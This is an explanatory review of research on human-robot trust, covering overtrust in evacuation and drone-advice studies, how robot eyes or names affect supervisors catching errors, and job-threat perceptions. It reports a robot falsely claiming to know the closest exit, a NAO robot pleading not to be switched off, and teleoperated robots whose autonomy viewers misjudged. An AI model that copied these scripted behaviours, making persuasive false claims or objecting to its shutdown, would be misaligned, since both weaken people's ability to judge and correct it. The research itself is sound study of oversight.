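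It is difficult to rule out that participants in a staged emergency doubted it was real. People who have signed up for an experiment have reason to doubt a fire that breaks out during it, but a fire that fooled everyone could make somebody panic and get hurt. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) give this as one reason for moving their research into virtual reality in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*.

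People are much less forgiving of robots in online experiments, which involve no danger. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), people had a limited time to find their way out of office-like mazes and could choose to use a robot guide. When the robot guided them badly, about half said they trusted it less. People's stated trust also correlated strongly with their decisions about whether to use the robot (0.745).

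The volunteers in the staged fire followed a bad robot more readily than people online did. A lack of real stakes can't alone explain this difference, because people online had nothing at stake either. The volunteers may have followed the robot out of fear, or because they wanted to cooperate with the experimenter. People online were at home, with no experimenter nearby to please.

A robot's words can also persuade people to follow it. For *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues paid Americans $3 each to explore a simulated office online. A robot led them to a meeting room, making an unnecessary figure of eight around some cubicles on the way. Then an emergency began, and a crowd of animated characters ran towards one exit while the robot pointed to another, equally far away, in the opposite direction. About 60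 people saw each of the robot's messages.

| Robot's message | Followed the robot (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Asked people to follow it | 22 |
| Asked, "because I am a robot" | 25 |
| Asked, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32 |
| Asked, "because I know the closest exit" | 44 |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than silence, and the figure for silence came from an earlier experiment. The claim to know the closest exit also did significantly better than the plain request. That claim was false, since neither exit was closer, but participants couldn't check it and had little time. It was probably reasonable for some of them to rely on the robot, given what it told them. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

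When the robot gave no message, 78% of people ran with the crowd. The volunteers in the staged fire had no crowd to follow, which may help explain why all of them followed the robot. Wagner's review also cites a physical test by Boukas and colleagues in which a robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

### A robot at a locked door

Booth and colleagues tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment. On several evenings in March 2016, they put a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, outside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator made it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to let anyone follow them inside, and less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

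Of the 16 people who arrived alone, 3 let the robot in (19%), compared with 10 of 14 groups (71%). The researchers then disguised the robot as a delivery robot from a made-up company, with a box of cookies on top, and 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in (76%). Nobody knew about the experiment until afterwards, so obedience to an experimenter can't explain these results.

The disguise had a large effect even though it didn't make the robot look more human. It gave the robot an obvious purpose, whereas people who met the plain version often said they couldn't tell what it was there to do. However, the disguised robot also said it was making a delivery, so the effect may have come partly from its words.

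The people who opened the door may not have trusted the robot. In 13 of the 15 encounters in which somebody mentioned that it might be a bomb, people let it through the door anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, and that some may have found it rude to refuse. One woman said she had helped only so that she could post a video on Snapchat.

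People also let human strangers through locked doors. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory experiment didn't include a human stranger with a box of cookies, so it can't show whether people are less careful with robots than with people.

### A robot adviser in military training

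*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) did compare a robot with a person, over a much longer period. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser that gathered intelligence and analysed threats. The adviser was a Furhat robot head for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

The cadets then considered an imaginary war. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about 4 million. After choosing, they read a recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The robot's advice changed the choices of 48.8% of its cadets, and the human's changed 47.6%. The groups were so small that the true difference could be as large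 as about 25 percentage points in either direction.

The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

Many cadets who worked with the robot questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another called it a program that saw only the end goal. At most 8% of responses openly deferred to the adviser, whether it was a robot or a person. Most cadets who changed their minds instead gave reasons of their own, such as the number of lives saved.

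These answers suggest that a robot can influence people who don't accept its authority, perhaps by drawing their attention to one side of a dilemma. But Tossell and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choices anyway. Their study also can't show overtrust, because the dilemma had no correct answer to judge the advice against.

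### Advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task that did have correct answers. Participants imagined directing a military drone to 12 places, some of which held enemies and others civilians. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. At each place:

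1. The participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Every picture had a symbol on it that meant either enemies or civilians.
2. One picture reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, and how confident they were.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed.
4. The participant answered again and rated their confidence again.
5. The participant chose whether to fire a missile.

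The robot disagreed with a random half of each participant's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Participants didn't know this, and nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing. But the robot had warned them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

In Experiment 1, 135 students worked with RoboThespian, a life-size humanoid with an expressive projected face. It was physically present for 66 of them and appeared as a projection of the same height for the other 69, but this made no difference to the robot's influence. When it disagreed, students reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

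These figures make it possible to check whether people followed the robot blindly. If they had reversed 58.3% of their answers without regard to which were right, they would have kept 41.7% of their correct answers and corrected 58.3% of their wrong ones:

0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 ≈ 0.46

If people had reversed their right and wrong answers at the same rate, about 46% of their final answers would have been correct. The actual figure was 53.8%, so they were still using some of their own information. To reach it, they would have had to reverse about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They also kept their first answer more often when they had been confident in it.

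This calculation assumes that people's first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, which may not always be true. In Experiment 2, the same method predicts about 45% accuracy, but actual accuracy was 41.3%, as if people had reversed correct answers more readily than wrong ones. The researchers' statistical models are better evidence. According to them, people in both experiments were less likely to reverse a correct answer.

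When two independent judges disagree, the more accurate one is more likely to be right, so people should defer to a robot that is better at the task than they are. Participants in Experiment 2 rated the robot as more capable than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5). They had no good evidence for this, but they also had little chance of discovering that they were wrong. Someone who was right 72% of the time would expect to agree with a 90%-accurate robot in about eight of 12 rounds. The random robot agreed in six, and few people would notice that difference during a hard task.

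People were therefore wrong to assume from the start that the robot was competent. Those who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often, and Holbrook and colleagues take this as further evidence that people trusted its ability and were not just deferring to it. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having listened to it. Students who switched to its answer in Experiment 1 were also no more confident afterwards (48% on average, compared with 49% before), which means many went along with it while still in doubt.

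### How much appearance explains

According to *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda on the subject, human-like robots invite people to trust them in a different way from a robot arm in a car factory. Holbrook and colleagues tested a similar idea in Experiment 2. They had 423 Americans do the drone task online with one of three animated robots, and recorded how often people reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed:

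- The humanoid from Experiment 1, with its speech, gestures and facial expressions: 67.9%.
- A motionless machine with cameras, which spoke the same lines: 68.9%.
- The same machine, which explained the task aloud but then gave its opinions only in a text box: 65.1%.

People followed the talking machine about as often as the humanoid, so the humanoid's body seems to have added nothing. Speech may have added a little, but the gap between the humanoid and the text-only machine is 2.8 percentage points, which chance could easily produce with a little over 800 disagreements in each group. Holbrook and colleagues found a significant effect, but their model also included the rare cases in which people changed their answers after the robot had agreed with them.

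Politeness is unlikely to explain most of the reversals. The text-only machine never reacted to people's choices, yet they deferred to it almost as often as to a humanoid that thanked them for changing their minds.

This is the best evidence on whether human-likeness causes overtrust, and it suggests that the effect is small, at least for this kind of task. The effect could be larger elsewhere, because participants rated the humanoid as only slightly more human-like than the text-only machine (2.61 against 2.30 out of 5), perhaps because both were animations on a screen. The task was also one that people expect machines to do well. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a human-like body could matter more when a robot has to negotiate or judge someone's intentions.

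Cues about a robot's role may matter more than a human shape. The cookie box and the promise of a delivery raised the share of people who let a robot into a dormitory by 57 percentage points. Some of the volunteers in the staged fire mentioned the lit sign, though Robinette and colleagues didn't test the robot without it. A sign or a delivery box gives people a reason to think a robot is supposed to be there and can do its job, whether or not that is true.

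A good track record can also lead people to trust a robot too much. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable trip and a dull drive to check on the cat. As the robot kept working, they trusted it more and checked less. In the fourth week, it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant didn't check. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and other people's reports influenced participants little or only temporarily compared with their own experience.

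The effect of human-likeness is much less certain in emergencies. Wagner and colleagues called it speculative in 2022 and planned to compare RoboThespian with a wheeled robot with arms in a virtual fire or shooting. Participants would first practise leaving by any exit they liked, so they would know they didn't have to follow the robot. A later physical study, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues' *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), used data from 14 people to predict how evacuees move and did not test the effect of human-likeness. Wagner also worked on that study, the staged fire, the online evacuations and the drone task, so much of the evidence on overtrust comes from overlapping teams.

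A fair test would also need a situation in which some people ignore the plainer robot. In the staged fire, all 26 volunteers followed a machine with pointer arms and a sign, so a humanoid could not have attracted more followers.

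## How a robot's looks affect the people supervising it

A robot's looks can make it easier or harder for a supervisor to catch its mistakes. The best-supported finding is that human-like features can interfere with supervision without increasing trust in the robot. Most of the evidence comes from industrial arms with a pair of eyes on a screen, so it applies better to features added to a machine than to full humanoid bodies.

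### Four acts of oversight

Suppose a worker is responsible for a robot that stacks boxes, and a box starts to slip. To prevent an accident, she has to do four things:

1. Look at the right place: she is watching the gripper when it happens, not the robot's face.
2. Notice the error: she sees that the box is moving in a way it shouldn't.
3. Judge its cause: she decides whether the grip is failing or the robot is only turning the box round.
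4. Stop the robot: she presses the button in time.

Each act depends on the ones before it, so a supervisor who manages each of the four acts nine times out of ten will deal with only about two-thirds of the robot's errors (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Experimenters have usually studied one or two of these acts at a time.

### Looking at the right place

Onnasch and Hildebrandt tested whether a human-like design distracts people who work with Sawyer, a one-armed industrial robot with a screen. Some participants worked with a version that had animated eyes on the screen, and others with a plain version. The human-like design did not raise trust, and it drew participants' gaze away from the work area. They also rated the robot with this design as less reliable.

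The robot's eyes were decorative because their movements were unrelated to what its arm was doing. People are used to watching someone's eyes to predict what they will do next, so a worker may keep glancing at a robot's eyes even when she can learn nothing from them.

Later, *The robot eyes don't have it* (Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested eyes that followed the robot's hand. In virtual reality, 38 people took a tool from Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, 40 times. When the eyes were on, trust rose by 0.07 on a five-point scale, and the eyes accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. People also took longer to complete the task with the eyes on, though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

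Participants' pupils were smaller when the robot had eyes, which Pilacinski and colleagues took as a sign that people were less comfortable with it. That interpretation is doubtful because pupils also widen with mental effort and shrink in bright light, and the robot's screen was on only when it had eyes. The slower handovers are better evidence that the eyes had a drawback.

A robot's eyes could be more useful to a worker if they look ahead to its next target than if they follow its hand, which she can watch herself. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) tested this with 42 people in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*. A Sawyer robot moved its arm towards one of six coloured squares, and participants had to indicate which one on a tablet as early as they could. The sooner they chose correctly, the more time they had for a memory task.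 A third of them saw eyes on the robot's screen that looked at the next square, a third saw arrows that pointed to it, and the rest saw a blank screen.

*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (2026) reports two later runs of an improved version, each with 42 new people. The table gives the average time in seconds before participants first looked at the correct square.

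| Sawyer's screen | 2025 experiment | 2026, first study | 2026, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 2.87 | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| Arrows | 3.01 | 2.93 | 2.59 |
| Blank | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.04 |

In 2025, people who saw the eyes looked at the right square sooner than those with a blank screen but did not choose it significantly sooner. Many said they had seldom used the eyes, and some couldn't tell whether the eyes were looking at the front or the back row. For the 2026 studies, the researchers explained the eyes beforehand and exaggerated their direction. This time, participants who saw the eyes chose a square about 0.6 seconds sooner than those with a blank screen.

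Half a second could matter to a worker whose hand is near the arm. The eyes helped, but perhaps not because they looked human. Participants rated the robot as looking about equally unlike a person whichever display they saw, and arrows also helped, though somewhat less than eyes. A maker could therefore use arrows to show workers where an arm is going and get much of the benefit without giving the robot a face.

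Human-like movement may help in a similar way. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, notes that people who pick up and place objects with a robot seem to respond faster and more accurately when its arm moves like a human's. The agency also warns that workers who misread where a robot is about to move could collide with it.

### Noticing an error

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch also tested what happens when a robot's eyes mislead people. In the middle of each experiment, the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square on two trials in a row. Only 9 of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows in the 2025 experiment noticed, compared with 47 of 56 in the 2026 studies.

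The main difference between the experiments was probably the instructions. In the 2026 experiment, participants knew that the eyes and arrows showed the robot's next move, so they had a reason to watch them and could tell when they were wrong. Of the 28 people who saw eyes, 24 noticed the errors, compared with 23 of the 28 who saw arrows, so human-likeness made almost no difference. The researchers asked about errors at the end of the session, so these figures measure how many people remembered a fault, not how quickly they spotted it.

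Whether people notice a robot's mistakes also depends on how carefully they check its work. Roesler and Onnasch studied this in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, with 44 people who built model circuit boards from Lego bricks. A Sawyer robot appeared to scan each box of bricks for mistakes before handing it over, so someone who trusted the scan could check less carefully. For some participants, the robot had moving eyes and the researchers introduced it as a colleague named Tom. The others saw the manufacturer's logo on its screen and read that it was a tool.

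People rated Tom less reliable than the tool (74 against 83 out of 100), although both versions worked the same way and made the same number of mistakes. A worker who doubts a robot has more reason to check what it does, but the time people took to assemble and check the boards did not differ significantly between the two versions. The human-like features seem to have worsened people's opinion of the robot without making them more careful, although an experiment this small could have missed a modest difference.

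Participants didn't slow down after the robot made mistakes either. Their average trust rose from 74 to 80 out of 100 over the first eight boxes, then fell to 73 after two of the next eight contained a wrong brick. Yet they were slightly faster at the end than just before the mistakes. They may have done some extra checking without slowing down overall, since they were still getting quicker at building the boards. Even so, a manager would have learned little about how closely these workers were checking by asking whether they had become more wary.

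### Judging what went wrong

In 2006, Madhavan and colleagues tested the "easy-error" hypothesis, which is that people lose more trust in a machine when it fails at something they would find easy. Such failures might reduce supervisors' trust more when the robot is human-like, because people may expect a robot with eyes to see what they can see. Supervisors might also forgive a human-like robot more readily for a mistake that a person could make.

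Roesler and Onnasch tested both ideas by changing the colour of the wrong brick. Some participants got a light grey brick instead of a dark grey one, a difference a person could easily overlook, and others got a pink one. Participants found the pink brick a harder mistake to understand, but they did not lose significantly more trust over it. Tom's eyes and name did not change how much trust people lost after either mistake.

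The experiment combined a face with a name and a story, so it can't show which of them lowered the reliability ratings. *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (2023) describes a test of the name and story alone. An industrial arm showed 51 people how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Some participants read a description of the arm as a colleague named Paul, and others read a description of it as a tool with the model name PR-5. Everyone had the correct solution on paper and had to press a mock emergency button if the robot departed from it.

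After the robot gave a wrong instruction, average trust fell from 85 to 64 out of 100, with no significant difference between Paul and PR-5. Since a name and a story did not lower trust or perceived reliability here, the eyes may have caused the lower ratings in the Lego experiment. But the two experiments used different robots and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The name and story did change how well people thought they understood the robot. Participants rated Paul 3.02 and PR-5 2.59 on a four-point transparency scale, although the two worked identically. A supervisor with this false sense of understanding might misdiagnose a fault, for example by assuming that "Paul" had been distracted when in fact its camera was dirty. The difference appeared on only one of four trust scales, and participants did not rate Paul as more human-like than PR-5, so the result needs replicating.

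People can also misjudge a robot that has made no mistake. In the 2025 experiment with coloured squares, 11 people thought the arm's movement was faulty because the arm didn't travel straight to its target. One suggested the robot was "faking" a move towards the wrong square. Average trust fell after the first set of trials, which contained no errors, and rose after the second set, which contained some. The researchers think people had misread the arm's curved path and then got used to it. Trust followed this pattern whether the screen showed eyes, arrows or nothing, so the robot's looks don't explain it.

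When people noticed misleading cues, their trust dropped sharply but soon mostly recovered. In the first of the 2026 studies, trust in the robot with eyes fell from 3.75 to 2.36 out of 5. After another 12 trials without an error, it had risen to 3.39. Trust in the robot with arrows fell from 4.14 to 3.18 and recovered to 3.93.

Those 12 trials took just over two minutes and were weak evidence that the robot had improved. Up to that point, the eyes or arrows had been wrong on 2 of 26 trials. If they had kept failing at random at the same rate, the chance of 12 correct trials in a row would still have been 38% ((24/26)¹² ≈ 0.38). People may therefore relax too soon after a fault, whether or not the robot has a face.

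### Costs without more trust

In the 2026 studies, average trust was lowest among the people who saw eyes, even though the eyes helped them most. The difference between the three groups was significant in only one of the two studies. These results give employers little reason to accept some distraction from a human-like robot in the hope that workers will trust it more.

In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, Wittmann (2024) also found no gain in trust from a human-like design. On a virtual assembly line, 65 people worked with either a mechanical-looking robot or a human-like one. Both groups trusted their robot more after working with it, but trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

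In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (Schreiter, 2022), people crossed paths with a self-driving industrial vehicle that sometimes carried a small humanoid robot pretending to drive. They reported more trust when the humanoid was there. This added trust is not clearly good for safety, because the humanoid wasn't steering and gave people no reason to think the vehicle would avoid them. If they watched the vehicle less closely as a result, they would be overtrusting it.

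Human-like features sometimes raise trust in industrial machines, but usually they don't. They can also interfere with work even when trust changes little or not at all. People looked away from the task in Onnasch and Hildebrandt's experiment and worked more slowly in the one by Pilacinski and colleagues. The experiments were small and relied heavily on students, who had little time to get used to the robots' eyes.

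### Stopping the robot

Supervisors also have to be willing to switch a robot off. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people hesitate to do this to a robot they have just worked with. The 85 people in the analysis did tasks with NAO, a small humanoid robot, which behaved sociably with some of them and like a machine with others. They could then choose whether to switch it off.

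Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* reports that a robot called NAO told 43 people, about half of the participants in a study, that it was afraid of the dark and said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" Thirteen of the 43 left it on. People were more likely to leave the robot on when it objected than when it stayed silent.

Every participant saw the same robot body, so the experiment shows the effect of the robot's words. It can't show whether people would have been quicker to switch off a plain metal box that made the same plea, although news coverage presented the result as a finding about cute or human-like robots. People hesitated longest when NAO had behaved like a machine and then objected, perhaps because they weren't expecting the objection.

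Leaving NAO on also did no harm, so people were free to be kind or curious. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a robot has a much stronger reason to stop it. The results are more relevant to less urgent decisions, such as whether to interrupt a home robot that is doing a job badly.

People might still hesitate to stop a human-like robot if its looks made them feel sorry for it. *Feeling with a robot* reviews experiments on whether human-like looks have this effect, and their results are mixed. Riek and colleagues showed participants films of people shouting at or pushing robots, and participants felt more sympathy for the human-looking robots. In an experiment by Nijssen and colleagues, participants decided whether to sacrifice a robot or a person to save a group of people. They were less willing to sacrifice a potential victim that the researchers had described in human terms,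 whatever it looked like.

The new experiment in *Feeling with a robot* used a more ordinary situation. Working online, 180 people completed a task by following instructions from a robot on video. The robot was either the humanoid Pepper or an industrial arm, and it was described in either human-like or technical terms. Participants could then sign a petition for the robot, write in a guestbook for it, or leave. Neither the robot's looks nor its description significantly affected what people did or how much empathy they reported. A further analysis suggested that people who tend to anthropomorphise machines may feel more empathy for robots.

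People grow fond of many machines that look nothing like humans. A bomb-disposal technician told the researcher Julie Carpenter that his team had named its robot Elly, and that he used to coax it along as he worked the controls. Carpenter's interviews raise the possibility that soldiers could put themselves in danger to save a robot. Oberlender and Erel (2025) cite experiments in which people saw care or interest in the gestures of robots shaped like a desk lamp or an arm.

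A robot's behaviour may therefore matter more than its shape. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster studied how 160 people responded to popular videos of Boston Dynamics' robots and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The results suggest that unexpectedly human-like abilities do more than appearance to make people see a mind in a robot, though appearance may attract more compassion. For makers, the clearest lesson from the switch-off experiment is to avoid programming a robot to object when someone turns it off.

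### Remote operators and misjudged abilities

A supervisor can misjudge a robot's abilities if a person is secretly or intermittently steering it. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the frame moving in time with the robot's, and Musk added that Optimus could not yet fold a shirt autonomously. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. Human operators were helping to control them, and at least one robot told a guest so when asked, but many people who watched videos of the event could not tell.

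1X has been more open about NEO, its home robot. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it in 2025, a remote operator controlled it for every chore she saw, and 1X told her and its buyers about the operators. Someone who sees only a short clip of NEO loading a dishwasher could still think its software is much better than it is.

Remote operation makes it harder for owners to judge how much to trust their robots. Suppose an operator gets 99 out of 100 tasks right and the robot's own software gets 90 right. If each handles half of the tasks, the owner sees 5.5 failures per 100 on average. She might then leave the robot alone with a pan on the stove, without knowing that it fails almost twice that often without an operator. She could also misjudge the cause of a fault, for example by blaming NEO's hands when it drops a glass because of a delay in the operator's connection.

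A human shape probably adds to the problem. A person who can pour a drink and hold a conversation can usually do many other things, but the same isn't true of a robot. EU-OSHA gives the example of a robot that people naturally try to talk to because it has eyes and ears, even though it can process only written text. The Tesla and 1X cases don't show how many viewers drew the wrong conclusion, or whether fewer would have if the robots had been plain arms on wheels.

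1X's disclosure helps people who buy a NEO, but not their guests. A light that came on whenever an operator was in control would help both groups judge what the robot could do on its own.

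## Do human-like robots feel like a greater threat to jobs?

Robots that could be mistaken for humans make people worry more about what sets humans apart. There is less evidence that such robots also make people fear for their jobs, and what there is suggests that looks matter most when people believe the robot can do the work better than they can. Ordinary industrial robots, which don't look human, also seem to make workers feel insecure.

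### Two kinds of threat

Psychologists who study conflict between human groups distinguish two kinds of threat, and both can apply to robots. Resource threat is the sense that robots endanger jobs and safety. Researchers often call it "realistic threat", whether or not the danger is real. Identity threat is the sense that robots endanger what makes humans distinct.

A robot can make people fear for their jobs without making them doubt that humans are special, and vice versa. Suppose a bakery buys an arm that packs loaves into crates. The packers may expect to lose their jobs, but the arm is unlikely to make them wonder what it means to be human. Now suppose a museum installs a lifelike android that chats with visitors about its childhood. Nobody loses a job, because nobody did that work before, but a visitor who mistook the android for a person may feel that humans are less special than she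 thought.

People who report one kind of threat usually report the other as well. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) measured each with five statements and found a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores. One of the resource-threat statements was about robots causing job losses and another was about robots endangering human safety, so a higher resource-threat score could mean that people feared for jobs, for safety or for both.

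### Androids and human distinctiveness

People generally want their own groups to be distinct from others. Vegetarians may resent someone who claims to be one of them but eats meat, because impostors make it less clear what being a vegetarian means. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) proposed that androids provoke a similar reaction because they could pass for human.

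In the first study, 182 people in Italy each saw pictures of one robot, which was either a mechanical robot such as a snake-like or wheeled machine, a humanoid with visible machinery, or an android. They rated four statements about the damage it could do, for example that it lessened the value of human existence or would soon control humans. In the second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three types and said how much each blurred the boundary between humans and machines. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

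| Type of robot | Damage to humans, first study | Damage to humans, second study | Blurred boundary, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 2.19 | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Humanoid | 2.62 | 3.08 | 2.72 |
| Android | 3.23 | 4.16 | 4.47 |

Androids worried people most in both studies, but the worry was mild. In the first study, people on average disagreed that an android would do damage. The students' scores for androids were just above neutral, and seeing all the robots together may have encouraged them to exaggerate the differences.

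The humanoids in these studies are the closest match for Digit or Optimus, which have human outlines but are plainly machines. The studies' humanoids scored only 0.43 points higher than the mechanical robots for damage in the first study, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 0.30 points higher in the second. An employer choosing between a humanoid and a robotic arm therefore has little reason to expect a large difference in identity threat.

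Ferrari and colleagues concluded that human-like looks caused the worry. In the first study, the type of robot no longer had a significant effect once they controlled for how human-like participants found it. But they had chosen the robots to differ in human-likeness, and one of the three statements they used to measure it was that the robot looked "too much like a human". Someone unsettled by the android for any reason might agree with both that statement and the ones about damage.

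People may also react differently when they meet an android in person. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which 24 people interacted with one, and 45 of their 70 comments included positive feelings.

None of the statements about damage mentioned jobs. Ferrari and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that androids might mainly threaten human identity, while humanoids and mechanical robots might arouse more fear of being replaced at work. If they are right, workers have more reason to see the less human-looking robots as rivals.

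### Looks combined with ability

Yogeeswaran and colleagues measured resource threat and tested whether the effect of a robot's looks depends on what people think robots can do. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with either NAO, the small humanoid, or Geminoid HI-2, an android with skin and hair made to look like the engineer who built it. Both robots spoke the same recorded words, and the researchers filmed them to look similar in size.

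Some participants heard that the new generation of robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The others heard only that robots could do these things. Everyone then rated how threatening they found robots in general, from 1 to 7, and how much they supported publicly funded robotics research, from 1 to 10.

| Robot in the film | Resource threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
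|---|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| NAO, outperforms people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Android, no comparison | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO, no comparison | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

When people heard that robots could outperform humans, both resource threat and identity threat were higher for the android than for NAO. The gaps were 0.63 and 0.91 points respectively, each roughly half a standard deviation. Without that comparison, the robot's appearance made no significant difference to either kind of threat. The comparison did not make NAO more threatening.

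The robot's appearance had opposite effects on support for research in the two situations. When robots outperformed people, support was 0.73 points lower after the android than after NAO. When there was no comparison, it was 0.73 points higher, though this difference was not quite significant. An experiment that varied only the robot's appearance could easily have missed both effects.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that an android that outperforms people is threatening because neither looks nor ability then separates humans from machines. But people may also have found the claims more believable coming from the android, which looks like a grown man, than from NAO, which doesn't look strong enough to outlift a person. In a pilot study, 85 people rated the two robots as about equally capable of the tasks, but the researchers didn't ask whether either robot could do them better than a person.

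If people feel threatened by the combination of human-like looks and ability, a company could make a highly capable robot less threatening by making it look more like a machine. If people mainly treat looks as evidence of ability, a machine-like design would reassure them only until they saw the robot work.

The experiment also used only robots with a human shape, so it can't show whether people would find a humanoid more threatening than an industrial arm that did the same job, which is the choice most factories face. And because it used only one android and one humanoid, some other difference between them, such as how eerie they looked, could have produced the result.

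### Does perceived capability explain the effect?

People can find robots more threatening without any change in how the robots look. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group reported more resource and identity threat. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and opposed robotics research more strongly. Both kinds of threat statistically helped to explain these attitudes, and resource threat was often more important.

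However, autonomy and capability are different traits. A robot that ignores orders could frighten people even if it were bad at its job, and a highly skilled robot could be completely obedient. The results show that beliefs about a robot can raise both threats, but not that people would fear an obedient robot more if it were better at the work.

Perceived capability could also help explain the results of Ferrari and colleagues. Their participants thought androids had more of the abilities needed to act and make decisions, such as planning and self-control, than mechanical robots did (3.17 against 2.50 out of 7). The researchers found no evidence that beliefs about the robots' feelings or human character traits explained the perceived damage, but they did not report the same check for planning and self-control. Some people may have worried about androids because they assumed that a robot with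 such a convincing face must be advanced in other ways.

More recent research from China suggests that robots' capability may affect more than people's opinions of them. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* (2026) describes evidence that exposure to highly capable robots makes people feel less in control of their lives, which makes them want clearer social rankings. Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, argue that people who feel threatened by robots become less inclined to help others. These findings don't show what a human-like body adds to these effects.

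Perceived capability probably explains part of the effect that researchers have attributed to appearance. It can't easily explain all of it, because the claim that robots outperform people had no significant effect when the film used NAO as the example. If people believed the claim in both versions of the film, the android's appearance must also have contributed.

### Losing one's own job

Most participants in these experiments were judging robots in general, not a robot that might replace them. *Robot Anthropomorphism and Job Insecurity* (Wang, Kim and Kim, 2025) reports seven studies that come closer to testing the threat of replacement, with participants who included call-centre workers and nurses as well as students and online volunteers. Human-like robots made people feel less secure in their jobs than machine-like ones did, especially people who tended to anthropomorphise technology.

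Wang and colleagues explain this through social comparison, which means judging oneself against others. People prefer to compare themselves with those who are similar to them, so a call-centre worker is more likely to measure herself against a robot that smiles and nods at a customer than against a server rack. The effect was weaker when the robot and the worker had distinct roles or worked together. An employer could therefore reduce the insecurity by changing the robot's duties without changing its body.

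The experimenters varied facial expressions and body movements, so the results don't isolate the effect of a human shape. A humanoid with a blank visor might prompt much less comparison than one with an expressive face. *How does service robot anthropomorphism affect human co-workers?* (2023) provides some further support for a link with job security. In the first of its two experiments, the perceived threat to job security statistically explained the effect of a service robot's human-likeness on employees' morale and resistance to robots.

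Comparison also matters when people choose whether to lose a job to a robot or a person. In experiments reported in Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni's *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), participants read about a firm that had to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Some judged as observers, while others imagined they were about to lose their own jobs (Boston University, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot*, 2019).

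Reynolds's *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (2019) reports that 67% of observers preferred a firm to replace workers with other people rather than robots, but only 40% of those who imagined losing their own jobs did. The project comprised 11 studies with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America. TUM's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) adds that people who had recently become unemployed reacted similarly.

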